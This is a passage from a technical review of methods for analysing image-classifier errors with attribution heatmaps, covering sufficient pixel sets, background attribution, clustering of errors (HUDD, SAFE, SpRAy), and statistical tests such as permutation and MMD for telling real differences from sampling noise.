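| Matched for class | No | No | Not reported |

The shared minimum for confidence may be the most important difference. At a threshold of 99%, the CIFAR-10 comparison includes only images that the network originally classified with at least that confidence, which for ResNet18 were 8,596 of the 10,000 test images. ResNet18's accuracy of about 95% implies roughly 480 errors, and many of them were probably among the 1,404 excluded images. In the remaining errors, the network was at least 99% confident in the wrong class, perhaps because of a few misleading pixels.

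This selection could reverse the result. Suppose 80% of a network's errors are hesitant, with sets that average 14% of the image, and 20% are confident, with sets that average 5%. Sets for correct predictions average 7.5% at any level of confidence. Researchers who studied all the errors would correctly find that errors need more of the image than correct predictions do, 12.2% on average, while those who studied only the confident errors would correctly find that they need less, 5%.

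However, errors on CIFAR-10 had smaller sets at every threshold in the study, including the lower ones, which exclude fewer errors. Selection can explain the whole conflict only if even the lowest threshold excluded most of the low-confidence errors.

Confidence could also affect the size of the sets directly. *Overinterpretation* reports that even among the images that passed the threshold, the network was less confident in its errors. Lower confidence should make the sets larger, because the network has less to lose before it falls below the threshold. The paper therefore rules out confidence as the reason errors had smaller sets. This is a good argument for CIFAR-10, but it doesn't apply to the ImageNet result, where errors had larger sets and lower confidence could be the reason. Kelly and colleagues leave the effect of confidence to future work.

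A fixed threshold is also sensitive to how the network scales its logits. *Overinterpretation* recalibrated its networks by dividing all their logits by a constant, so that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. For one network, VGG16, the number of test images with a confidence of at least 99% fell from 9,048 to 23, and the average set grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image. Under the rule that ReX uses, the sets would have stayed the same, because dividing all the logits by a constant never changes which class comes first.

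The masking value is a less likely explanation. Preprocessing normally subtracts the average colour, so setting a pixel to 0 afterwards is roughly the same as replacing it with the average, and the two studies therefore masked their images in much the same way. However, a network predicts some class even when the whole image is masked. If that class is "bird", ReX needs almost no pixels to explain any "bird" prediction. This should affect few images in a dataset with 1,000 classes, but with ten classes it could distort the comparison if "bird" predictions are more common among the errors.

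The number of classes and the size of the images may also matter. ImageNet has many similar classes, so a network may need fine detail from several parts of an animal to choose between two breeds, and may still choose wrongly. CIFAR-10 has few pairs of classes this similar. Like CIFAR-10, MNIST has small images and ten classes, but errors there had larger explanations. This suggests that small images are not the whole reason, although the comparison is loose because VeriX+ measures something very different.

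Running both searches on the same networks, with all errors included, would show how much of the conflict comes from the rules. Until then, the size of a sufficient set does not support a general claim that errors rest on more or less evidence.

### Attribution to the background

Errors may also differ in where the evidence lies. Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, measured how much of a heatmap falls on the background. If Aᵢ is the score of pixel i, and Mᵢ is 1 inside the outline of the object and 0 outside it, the context share is

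V = Σ Aᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) / Σ Aᵢ

Adhikari and colleagues applied this to a ResNet50 network on two datasets with known outlines, explaining the predicted class each time. They used 3,602 images from ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and includes versions with the object on a different background. They also used 10,149 images from ImageNet-CS, which keeps the original background but adds fog, snow, blur or other damage.

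The context share was about 20% higher for errors than for correct predictions on ImageNet-9, and about 10% higher on ImageNet-CS. The paper does not specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points. If the share for correct predictions were 35%, the share for errors would be 42% with a relative increase of 20%, or 55% with an increase of 20 points.

They did not match the two groups for size, confidence or class. Their reported accuracy implies that ResNet50 made about 148 errors on the original ImageNet-9 pictures and about 650 when the background came from the next class on the list. In many of the errors on altered pictures, the network may have named the background's class, and a heatmap for that class should highlight the background. This error mechanism is real, but the experimenters built it into the images, so it may be much less common among ordinary errors.

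Untidy heatmaps could also raise the context share. Suppose an object covers 20% of the image, and a focused heatmap puts 40% of its score on the background. If low confidence or noise spreads a quarter of the score evenly over the whole image, the context share rises to 50% (three quarters of 40% plus a quarter of 80%), even though the network relied on the same evidence.

When Adhikari and colleagues replaced the background with black, noise or the average colour, the background still received about 30% of the score. Grad-CAM and related methods start from a coarse grid, so some of the score may spill over the edge of the object. The context share was about the same for objects that filled less than 20% of the image as for those that filled 30% to 50%, although spillover might be expected to raise it for small objects. A difference in object size between errors and correct predictions is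 therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The context share can also be too low. In one picture, a sofa stands beside a lake, and ResNet50 predicted scenes such as "lakeside" and "coast". The Grad-CAM heatmap for the top prediction nevertheless highlighted the sofa. An analyst who saw only the heatmap would conclude that the network had relied on the sofa and confused it with something else.

The accuracy figures are better evidence that backgrounds cause errors, because they do not depend on any attribution method. The table compares ResNet50 with a version trained only on ImageNet-9.

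| Background | ResNet50 | ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| From another image of the same class | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| From a random class | 83.8% | 76.2% |
| From the next class on the list | 82.1% | 72.2% |
| Black | 88.1% | 84.5% |

Pasting a cut-out object onto another picture leaves visible edges, which may themselves reduce accuracy. But the pictures in the second and third rows all have these edges and differ only in where the background came from. ResNet50 lost a further 5.8 points when the background came from a random class, or about 209 more errors in 3,602 images. The network trained on less data lost 14.5 points.

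Its heatmaps show a similar difference. With ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that does not use gradients, the average context share was above 60% for the network trained on ImageNet-9 and below 40% for the ordinary ResNet50. The network whose accuracy depended more on the background also had the higher context share, so the measure seems to contain some information about reliance on the background. This compares two networks, though, and the share may be less informative about the errors of a single network.

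### When right and wrong predictions share a cue

A network can make errors for a repeatable reason even when the heatmaps of its errors look no different from those of its correct predictions. A chest X-ray experiment by Viviano and colleagues is probably an example. A network learned to detect pneumonia from X-rays taken with the beam passing through the patient either from front to back or from back to front. 90% of the images with pneumonia came from one of these views in the training set and from the other in the test set.

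The networks scored an average AUROC of only 0.20 on the test set, compared with 0.76 when neither the training set nor the test set linked the view to the disease. Random guessing would score 0.50 and using only the view would score 0.10, so the networks must have relied heavily on the view or on something closely related to it. This reliance clearly caused many errors, yet Viviano and colleagues saw no obvious difference between the average heatmaps of correct and wrong predictions.

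The most likely reason is that the networks relied on the view for both correct and wrong predictions. The view indicated the correct diagnosis in about 10% of the test images, so a network that followed it was right on those and wrong on the other 90%. Heatmaps that accurately showed this reliance would look alike in both groups.

The synthetic images with crosses were different. The position of the box pointed to the wrong answer in every test image, so the network could predict correctly only by using something else. The averages for correct and wrong predictions could therefore differ clearly. Comparing correct and wrong predictions shows a misleading cue best when the network relies on it only in its errors. If the network always relies on the cue, the heatmaps of its correct predictions contain it too.

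The way Viviano and colleagues prepared the averages may also have hidden differences. They combined 100 images from each of ten networks, trained with different seeds, and discarded the signs of the scores, so a shoulder that counted towards pneumonia in one image and against it in another looked the same in both. They then smoothed the heatmaps and set the lower half of the scores to zero. They do not say whether they matched correct and wrong predictions for confidence or for the mix of healthy and sick patients.

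In the other X-ray experiment, networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and most images of sick patients came from one hospital in training and another in testing. The average AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.70. The average heatmap over all test images had higher scores on the shoulder when the hospital was a useful cue in training. So comparing a network trained with the misleading cue to one trained without it revealed a difference that was not apparent between the right and wrong predictions of the same network.

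## Do errors fall into groups once enough are collected?

Large collections of errors contain groups, at least when many errors share an obvious cause such as blur. In a test on six networks, the best clustering methods recovered nearly all the causes that researchers had planted, but they often missed causes behind fewer than 5% of the errors. In another study, some of the clearest clusters were unrelated to the feature the researchers were looking for.

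### Clustering errors by heatmap or by appearance

HUDD and SAFE are methods that sort a network's errors into clusters. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they have in common. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods and compares many variants of them.

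HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, where a DNN is a deep neural network) groups errors by what the network relied on. It works as follows:

1. Apply layer-wise relevance propagation to each misclassified image and keep the scores of the neurons in every layer, not only those of the pixels. Rescale the scores so that different layers have the same range.
2. For each layer, compute the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of images.
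3. For each layer, start with every image in its own cluster and keep merging the clusters that fit together best. Stop at the number of clusters beyond which adding more would barely reduce the distances within them.
4. Choose the layer with the tightest clusters, meaning the lowest value of

W = (1/K) Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) dⱼ

Here K is the number of clusters, n is the number of images, nⱼ is the number in cluster j, and dⱼ is the average distance between two images in that cluster.

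This rule may favour small layers, because distances add up more differences in layers with more scores. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the heatmap has 43,264 scores in the eighth layer and 4,096 in the tenth. If individual scores differ by the same typical amount in both layers, distances in the eighth are about 3.25 times as large.

SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction) uses transfer learning: it passes the misclassified images through VGG-16, a separate network that has learned general visual features from ImageNet, and doesn't examine the inside of the failing network. It then compresses the features with principal component analysis and clusters them with the DBSCAN algorithm.

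DBSCAN groups points in dense regions. A point with enough neighbours within a set distance is a core point. Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours. DBSCAN leaves all other points unassigned as noise.

SAFE groups images that have similar VGG-16 features, so its clusters show what kind of image the tested network gets wrong but not what that network relied on. HUDD groups images with similar relevance scores, even if they look quite different to a person.

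### A test with planted causes

Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 pipelines. Each combined one of 11 ways of describing the images, one of three options for compressing the descriptions (none, principal component analysis or UMAP) and one of three clustering algorithms (k-means, DBSCAN or its variant HDBSCAN).

Eight of the 11 descriptions came from four networks pretrained on ImageNet, each used both as it was and after further training on the task's images. Two were heatmaps, one of the pixels and one of the layer that HUDD selects. The last came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

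They tested the pipelines on errors by six networks designed for cars. Four process computer-generated images to detect gaze direction, closed eyes, head position or unattended children. The other two process real road images to predict the steering angle or the positions of other cars.

Nobody knows the true causes of most ordinary errors, so Attaoui and colleagues created errors with known causes. They altered images that a network had handled correctly, so that it would fail on them. Some alterations affected the whole image: noise, blur, darkness or a smaller scale. Others were local, such as a mask, a hand, sunglasses, eyeglasses or an unfamiliar object. This produced 1,990 altered images and 29 combinations of network and cause. The researchers also included some of each network's ordinary errors.

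They measured purity and coverage. A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have its most common planted cause, and clusters without altered images do not count. A pipeline covers a cause if at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster have that cause. The table gives averages over the six networks for pipelines that use UMAP and DBSCAN.

| Description of the images | Purity | Coverage |
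|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100.0% |
| Xception | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| HUDD heatmaps | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Pixel heatmaps | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| Autoencoder | 62.9% | 54.6% |
| VGG-16 after further training | 40.4% | 16.7% |

The four networks trained only on ImageNet did best. Further training used images without the planted alterations, and Attaoui and colleagues think this training made the networks forget features that would have revealed the alterations.

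The VGG-16 pipeline produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it covered, or about six per cause. An analyst who treated each cluster as a separate error mechanism would greatly overestimate the number of mechanisms.

### Why the heatmaps did worse

The 18 pipelines based on heatmaps had average purities of 43% to 63%. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps cannot capture a cause that affects every pixel. A network may respond to the mouth in one blurred face and to the eyes in another, so the heatmaps differ even though both images are blurred. Noise, blur, darkness and scaling account for 24 of the 29 planted causes, so the test favoured methods that compare the overall appearance of images.

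HUDD may put a blurred face and a noisy one in the same cluster if the network relied on the mouth in both, so low purity is not necessarily a fault. Such a cluster doesn't help an engineer decide what kind of images to collect, but it may be the right grouping for someone who wants to know what the network relied on.

A purity of around 60% is also hard to interpret without knowing the cluster sizes. In the gaze data, four planted causes and the ordinary errors each make up a fifth of the images. Very large random clusters would have a purity of only about 20%, but random pairs of images would average 58%, because any pair with one altered image is at least 50% pure. Attaoui and colleagues report cluster sizes only for the VGG-16 pipeline. Its clusters for planted causes averaged about 11 images, so chance cannot explain its purity of 94%.

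The paper also gives conflicting figures for HUDD and does not explain the difference. With UMAP and DBSCAN, the detailed results show purities of 59% to 70% for the gaze, closed-eye and head-position networks. A later summary gives an average of 99% for the same three networks, which would put HUDD almost level with the best pipelines.

### Do ordinary errors form groups too?

Images with the same planted cause are alike by construction, so grouping them together does not show that ordinary errors form groups. Attaoui and colleagues therefore also studied errors without planted causes from three of the networks, and inferred likely causes from the simulator settings used to generate each image. One was a gaze angle near 22.5 degrees, the border between two classes, where a network can easily misclassify images. Others were a head turned completely to one side and an unrealistic pupil position.

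On these errors, HUDD with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity of all 99 pipelines, at 92%, compared with 87% for the VGG-16 pipeline. The VGG-16 pipeline found all the inferred causes and HUDD found 91% of them. A cause counted as found if it was the most common one in some cluster, which was a lower standard than before.

These purities are less impressive than they look, because random clusters can also be pure when most errors share a cause. For the closed-eye network, 279 of the 283 errors had an unrealistic pupil position, so random clusters would be about 99% pure. The most common cause accounted for 50% of the head-position errors and 16% of the gaze errors. Averaged over the three networks, very large random clusters would therefore have a purity of about 55%. HUDD and VGG-16 scored well above this, but four pipelines with further training scored only 52% to 55%.

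This is fairly good evidence that heatmaps of ordinary errors can form groups related to image content, but weaker evidence that the groups reflect mechanisms that cause the errors. The pipelines clustered only errors, and faces turned in the same direction probably have similar heatmaps whether or not the network classifies them correctly.

### Causes behind a small share of the errors

Attaoui and colleagues also varied how common each planted cause was. They created ten sets of errors for each network and tested eight of the best pipelines on them. They counted a cause as infrequent if its share was below the median of 18%.

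| Pipeline | Coverage of frequent causes | Coverage of infrequent causes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98% | 71% |
| VGG-16, k-means | 86% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, k-means | 77% | 34% |

According to the paper's abstract, the good results hold even for causes behind a small percentage of the errors. This is reasonable for the VGG-16 pipeline when a cause accounts for 5% to 20% of the errors, since its average coverage in that range was above 90%. No pipeline did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%.

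In the ten-class example, 5% of the 500 errors would be 25 images. But it is unclear whether the share or the number of images matters more, because the rarest causes had very few images, only two in some of the closed-eye sets.

### When the clearest cluster is the wrong one

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps, on a harder task. In the most difficult datasets, which had two classes of 500 images, a misleading cue pointed to the right class in 98% of the images. SpRAy had to find the ten images in each class where the cue pointed to the wrong one.

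On unseen pictures of coloured squares, the network classified only 1.8% of one group of such exceptions correctly. But SpRAy analysed training and validation images, and the networks had often memorised the training images. The network therefore classified most of the ten exceptions correctly, although it would get new images of the same kind wrong.

The table shows the groups of exceptions that SpRAy identified in each class and how many of their images really were exceptions.

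| Images | Misleading cue | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | Background brightness | 10 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
| Smiling and other faces | Opacity of a watermark | 6 of 30 | 7 of 12 |
| Healthy and cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | No usable group | 8 of 11 |
| Non-blond and blond people | Gender | No usable group | No usable group |

SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by another feature instead. A few images of healthy tissue contained a black bar, and these formed a cluster that distracted from the colour cast. The portraits of blond and non-blond people often clustered by background colour rather than gender.

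These features may have influenced the networks. The black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so a network could have learned to treat it as a sign of health. But the researchers had no labels for the black bar or the background colour and did not investigate whether either affected accuracy. It is therefore unknown whether the clusters, though clearly visible, were related to errors.

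Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, even when the right groups were present. Of k-means, DBSCAN, HDBSCAN and hierarchical clustering, only DBSCAN produced acceptable results, and only occasionally. The researchers outlined the groups in the table by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots, after trying many settings.

The choice of network layer mattered most. An intermediate layer worked best for the squares, while one of the last layers usually worked best for the other images. The researchers could compare each plot with the true groups, and they doubt that someone who didn't know the groups would get the same result. An analyst of real errors doesn't know them, and may choose the plot with the most convincing clusters.

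How well the heatmaps clustered seemed to depend on how consistent they were within a group and how much they differed between groups. Some heatmaps of faces were easy to read but did not separate the groups, while less readable heatmaps of the squares often separated them very well.

These results don't necessarily conflict with DBSCAN's success in the study by Attaoui and colleagues, because the tasks were very different. The exceptions made up 2% of a class, and all the pipelines of Attaoui and colleagues also did badly in that range. The cues were also subtler. Every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied, whereas Attaoui and colleagues reduced the brightness of their dark images to 30% of the original. Both studies also suggest that UMAP can split one group into several. In the *Reproducibility study*, it often broke the majority group into smaller clusters, and in the study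 by Attaoui and colleagues, the VGG-16 pipeline produced six clusters per cause.

### Setting a minimum group size

One way to avoid reading too much into small clusters is to set a minimum size, M, in advance. A group of similar errors then counts as a failure pattern only if it has at least M members, and errors outside such groups belong to no pattern. DBSCAN similarly leaves isolated points unassigned.

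The errors without a pattern may still have repeatable causes. Suppose the 500 errors in the ten-class example come from five common mechanisms with 50 errors each and 50 rare mechanisms with five errors each. If M is 10, even a perfect clustering method leaves the 250 errors from the rare mechanisms without a pattern.

Collecting more errors would show whether those without a pattern come from rare mechanisms or from causes that never recur. With 3,000 errors from the same source, each rare mechanism would account for about 30, well above the minimum for a group. If the 250 errors instead had causes that never recur, about half of the 3,000 would still have no pattern. The share of errors without a pattern is therefore not very informative by itself, but whether it shrinks as the sample grows is.

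For this comparison, the minimum group size, M, has to stay fixed. If the analyst sets it at 2% of the errors, it rises from 10 to 60 as the sample grows from 500 errors to 3,000, and the rare mechanisms still produce too few errors to reach it. However, larger samples can also contain larger coincidental groups, so an M of 10 may be strict enough for 500 errors but too low for 3,000.

### Errors next to correct predictions

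HUDD and SAFE analyze only the errors. When there are few errors, comparing each one with the many correct predictions of the same class can be more informative.

Fel argues that attribution heatmaps show which parts of an image influence a network's prediction but not what features the network detects there. His method, CRAFT, extracts the concepts a network uses and estimates how important each one is. An analyst can use such scores to map the different strategies behind a prediction by placing images close together if the same concepts were important for them.

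Suppose a network predicts "lemon" for 1,000 images and is right about 950 of them. It recognises some lemons mainly by the texture of their peel and others by their shape. Three of the 50 errors are oranges with lemon-like peel. They may look like scattered points on a map of the errors alone, because each has at most two similar neighbours there. If the map includes all 1,000 images, the oranges lie among hundreds of real lemons that the network recognised by their peel.

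In this case the errors look scattered only because the analyst removed the images that would have given them context. The network misclassified the oranges by applying its usual strategy, which works for most lemons, to a fruit with similar peel.

A map always places an image somewhere, even if the network used a strategy that none of the correct predictions share. Prototypical concept-based explanations address this by measuring how typical a prediction is. For each image, the method computes a vector v with one relevance score per concept, where a concept usually corresponds to one channel in a late layer of the network. It then describes the vectors of a class with a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of K bell-shaped distributions:

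p(v) = Σₖ πₖ N(v; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each component k represents one typical strategy. Its mean μₖ gives the usual relevance of each concept, its covariance matrix Σₖ describes how much images vary around that mean, and its weight πₖ is the share of images that follow the strategy. The image closest to the mean serves as a prototype that an analyst can look at. A new prediction with a low likelihood p(v) is unusual for its class.

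Suppose half of all lemons have relevance scores near 0.7 for peel and 0.2 for shape, and the other half have the reverse, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each score. An orange with scores of 0.68 and 0.22 is very close to the first strategy. A yellow car with scores of 0.1 for each feature is far from both strategies, and its log-likelihood is about 18 lower than the orange's. For the car, the network must have relied mainly on something other than peel and shape, perhaps the background.

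The mixture needs many images, but most of them can be ones the model classified correctly. The method can therefore judge a single error, whereas a cluster requires several similar errors. However, the likelihood measures how unusual a prediction is, not whether it is wrong. The orange would pass as a typical lemon, while a real lemon in a strange photograph might not. If the method flagged 30% of the errors in the ten-class example and 5% of the correct predictions, it would flag 150 errors and 475 correct predictions.

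### When a cluster counts as an error mechanism

A cluster of errors may only reflect what is common in the dataset. Suppose the network misclassifies 50 of the 1,000 cats in the ten-class example, and 12 of the 50 form a cluster because they are all on lawns. If 240 of the 1,000 cats are on lawns, their error rate is 5%, the same as for cats in general. The cluster is real, but it only reflects how common lawns are in the cat photos.

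If only 60 cats are on lawns, their error rate is 20%, compared with 4% for the other 940, which is much better evidence of an error mechanism. HUDD and SAFE do not provide this comparison by themselves, because they do not count the similar images that the network classified correctly.

The cluster should also appear in new errors when the analyst keeps the same layer and settings. If it was only the most striking result among dozens of plots, it may well disappear. If about a quarter of the next 50 misclassified cats are also on lawns, and the error rate for cats on lawns is still high, the cluster is unlikely to be a coincidence.

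Even then, the lawn might not be the cause. Cats on lawns may be further from the camera, for example, and the network may often misclassify small cats, whatever the background. Replacing the lawn while leaving the cat unchanged would help distinguish these two explanations.

Some error mechanisms form no separate cluster, however many errors an analyst collects. For example, Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia networks probably relied on the same cue for correct and wrong predictions.

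## How can a real difference be told apart from sampling noise?

An analyst can check for sampling noise by comparing the errors with equally small groups of correct predictions. In the ten-class test set, for example, the class "dog" has 950 correct and 50 wrong predictions. If the explanations of 50 randomly chosen correct predictions often look as unstructured as those of the 50 errors, the small number of errors is enough to explain the lack of structure.

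### Decisions to make in advance

The analyst should choose the class to explain, the attribution method and the statistics before comparing the two groups. Someone who tries dozens of combinations and reports the most striking result will probably find a difference even if the groups don't really differ. In this example, every heatmap explains the predicted class, "dog", and comes from the same method with the same settings.

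Structure within individual heatmaps and structure shared across a group need separate statistics. The average entropy of the heatmaps can measure structure within individual maps. For shared structure, one option is split-half agreement. The analyst randomly divides the group into two halves, averages the heatmaps in each half, and correlates the two averages pixel by pixel, then takes the mean correlation over, say, 100 random divisions. If the heatmaps share a pattern, both averages contain it and the correlation is high.

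Split-half agreement only measures what the whole group has in common. To look for clusters, the analyst could instead use the average correlation between each heatmap and the three most similar ones in its group.

### Drawing matched subsamples

The comparison works as follows:

1. Compute the statistic for the 50 errors.
2. Draw 50 of the 950 correct predictions at random and compute the same statistic for them.
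3. Repeat the draw 1,000 times.
4. Count the subsamples that are at least as scattered as the errors, add 1, and divide by 1,001.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a value at least this extreme if the differences were due only to chance. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the errors as one of the possible groups, so the p-value is never zero. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) uses the same formula to compare samples of bacteria.

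Suppose the entropies of the correct predictions have a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors have a mean entropy of 8.55, about 230 of the 1,000 subsamples will be at least as scattered, which gives p = 231/1,001 = 0.23. Groups of 50 correct predictions are often this scattered, so there is little evidence of a difference. If the errors have a mean entropy of 8.68, only about four subsamples will be at least as scattered, which gives p = 5/1,001 = 0.005 and makes chance an unlikely explanation.

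These p-values come from a one-sided test of whether errors are more scattered. Errors can also be more compact, so a two-sided test is safer. It roughly doubles the p-values, to 0.46 and 0.01.

The subsamples match the errors in size and predicted class, but they show dogs, while the errors show cats, horses and other objects. The analyst can therefore draw a second set of subsamples that matches the errors' labelled classes. If 20 of the 50 errors are cats, each new subsample includes 20 correctly classified cats, with heatmaps that explain "cat". These subsamples contain the same mix of objects as the errors, but their heatmaps explain several classes instead of only "dog".

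Neither set of subsamples is a perfect comparison, but together they are informative. If the errors have less in common than 50 correctly classified dogs, but as much as a mix of 50 correctly classified cats, horses and other objects, the variety of objects may be enough to explain the lack of structure.

### Plotting structure against the number of heatmaps

Split-half agreement rises with the size of the group, because larger halves give less noisy averages. If any two heatmaps in a group of n have an average correlation of r, the expected agreement is approximately

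R = (n/2)r / (1 + (n/2 − 1)r)

The table shows the result for two values of r.

| Heatmaps in the group | Agreement if r = 0.05 | Agreement if r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 950 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Suppose r is 0.05 for both errors and correct predictions. Agreement is then 0.96 for the 950 correct predictions but only 0.57 for the 50 errors, although the errors have just as much in common. If the analyst plots agreement against n for random subsets of each group, the two curves coincide up to n = 50, where the errors run out. This suggests that the errors look less structured only because there are fewer of them.

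If r is only 0.02 for the errors, their curve lies below the other at every size, and at 50 heatmaps the agreement is 0.34 compared with 0.57. Sample size cannot explain a gap that appears at every size. The gap narrows in very large groups because averaging eventually reveals even a weak common pattern, so the analyst should always compare the curves at the same n.

All the points on the errors' curve come from the same 50 images, so they are not independent evidence. Extending the curve to a few hundred errors, for example by using out-of-fold predictions, would make it more convincing.

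A lasting gap can also arise when the errors mix several patterns. Suppose there are nine equally common patterns, and two heatmaps have a correlation of 0.18 if they share a pattern and zero if they don't. The average over all pairs of errors is then about 0.18/9, or 0.02. Sorting the errors by pattern would show that each kind is more consistent than the correct predictions, with an expected agreement of 0.40 for six errors with the same pattern and 0.14 for six correct predictions. But with only six heatmaps, the measured agreement could easily be far from the expected value.

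### Permutation tests

A permutation test is similar to matched subsampling, but draws from both groups. The analyst pools all 1,000 heatmaps, labels 50 of them "errors" at random, recomputes the difference between the groups, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random labellings that give a difference at least as large as the real one, again with 1 added to both the count and the total.

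The test relies on exchangeability, which means that if errors and correct predictions have the same distribution of heatmaps, any 50 of the 1,000 are equally likely to be the errors. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this gives exact control of the false positive rate even in small samples. Checking every labelling would take far too long, but *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that a random selection of them also gives a valid test.

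Matched subsampling is slightly less strict than the permutation test. Its subsamples all come from the same 950 images, so their averages vary about 5% less than the difference between two independent groups would. A test at the 5% level therefore gives false positives about 6.3% of the time. Matched subsamples are useful for showing what 50 correct predictions look like, but the permutation test gives the better p-value.

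Permutation tests can also mislead when the question is only about averages. Suppose errors and correct predictions have the same average entropy, but the entropies of errors vary 50% more. Random labelling mostly puts correct predictions in the "error" group, so the test underestimates how much the average of 50 real errors can vary. A test at the 5% level would then find a difference in the averages about 17% of the time. Dividing the difference by its standard error largely corrects this, if the standard error is calculated from each group's own variance and recalculated for each labelling.

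An analyst can use all 500 errors and 9,500 correct predictions together by computing the difference within each predicted class, averaging the ten differences, and shuffling the "error" and "correct" labels only within each class. This prevents differences in the mix of classes between the two groups from affecting the result.

### Comparing whole heatmaps

Entropy and split-half agreement each reduce the heatmaps to one number, so they miss some differences. A kernel two-sample test compares the whole heatmaps, using a function k, called a kernel, that measures how similar two heatmaps are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between the two heatmaps and w is the kernel's width. SpRAy often uses the same function to weight its links.

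The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If x and x′ are errors and y and y′ are correct predictions, its square is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

MMD is large if heatmaps resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions. If the kernel multiplies two heatmaps pixel by pixel and sums the products, MMD² is the squared distance between the groups' average heatmaps, so the test cannot detect differences that leave the averages unchanged.

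Suppose every correct prediction has a score of 0.5 on the left ear and 0.5 on the right. Half of the errors have a score of 1 on the left ear and 0 on the right, and the other half have the reverse. Both groups have the same average scores, but with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the MMD² between them is 0.13.

With a kernel width of 0.5, the same heatmaps give an MMD² of 0.77. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that values from different kernels are not comparable, so the analyst has to fix the kernel first and judge the result with a permutation test. A common choice for the width is the median distance between pairs of pooled heatmaps, which does not bias the test because it does not depend on which images are errors.

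This formula for MMD² is biased upwards when either group is small, as is the distance between two average heatmaps. Permutation also solves this problem, because every random labelling keeps the groups at 50 and 950, so its MMD² has the same bias.

*A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version that is hundreds of times faster but loses about a factor of √2 in power. With 50 errors, the extra speed isn't worth the lost power, because the similarities between 1,000 heatmaps need to be computed only once.

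Two-sample tests have been used on attributions before. *Explanation Shift* (2023) compared two datasets with two features each. Each feature had the same distribution in both datasets, but the features were correlated in only one. Tests on individual features could not detect this difference, but tests on their SHAP scores did. However, each dataset had 50,000 samples, a thousand times the number of errors for one class here.

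A significant MMD also does not show how the heatmaps differ. Cats and dogs have different shapes, so the heatmaps of cats predicted as dogs may differ from those of dogs without being any less structured.

### Testing many pixels or many classes

An analyst can test each pixel to find out where two average heatmaps differ. At the 5% significance level, about 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image will appear to differ by chance.

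The Bonferroni correction, which Kelly and colleagues used for some of their comparisons of networks, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The difference at a pixel then counts as significant only if its p-value is below about one in a million. With 50 errors and 950 correct predictions, this requires an observed difference of about 0.71 standard deviations. Shrinking the heatmaps to a 14 by 14 grid leaves 196 tests and lowers the required difference to about 0.53 standard deviations.

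A permutation test can account for the similarity between neighbouring pixels, unlike a Bonferroni correction. The analyst shuffles the group labels many times and records the largest standardised difference in the image each time. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maximums. The test is therefore less strict when large areas of the heatmap rise and fall together. Viviano and colleagues compared average heatmaps by eye, and this test would have shown them roughly how large a difference chance could produce.

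Testing all ten classes separately also requires a correction. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. No class therefore passes unless the smallest p-value is at most 0.005. The earlier p-value of 5/1,001 is just under this limit, but doubling it to allow for differences in either direction puts it over.

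### Several heatmaps of the same image

Heatmaps pooled from five networks trained with different seeds are not independent, because networks tend to misclassify the same images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), a study of skin images, every network misclassified the same 823 images. If all images had been equally likely to be misclassified, the overlap would usually have been between zero and three images.

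In the earlier example of five seeds, the 2,500 heatmaps of errors come from 1,300 images, 300 of which appear five times. If heatmaps of the same image have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,500 are equivalent to about 1,136 independent ones. A test that ignores the repeats underestimates the standard error by about a third.

The solution is to resample images instead of heatmaps. The analyst draws 10,000 test images at random with replacement, includes all five heatmaps of an image each time that image is drawn, and recomputes the difference between errors and correct predictions. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. If several images show the same patient or come from the same video, the analyst should resample patients or videos.

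### What a small sample can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest difference between two averages that an analyst can detect with 80% power is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The last column of the table assumes that entropy has a standard deviation of 0.5 and converts the difference into the additional area over which a heatmap would have to spread its score.

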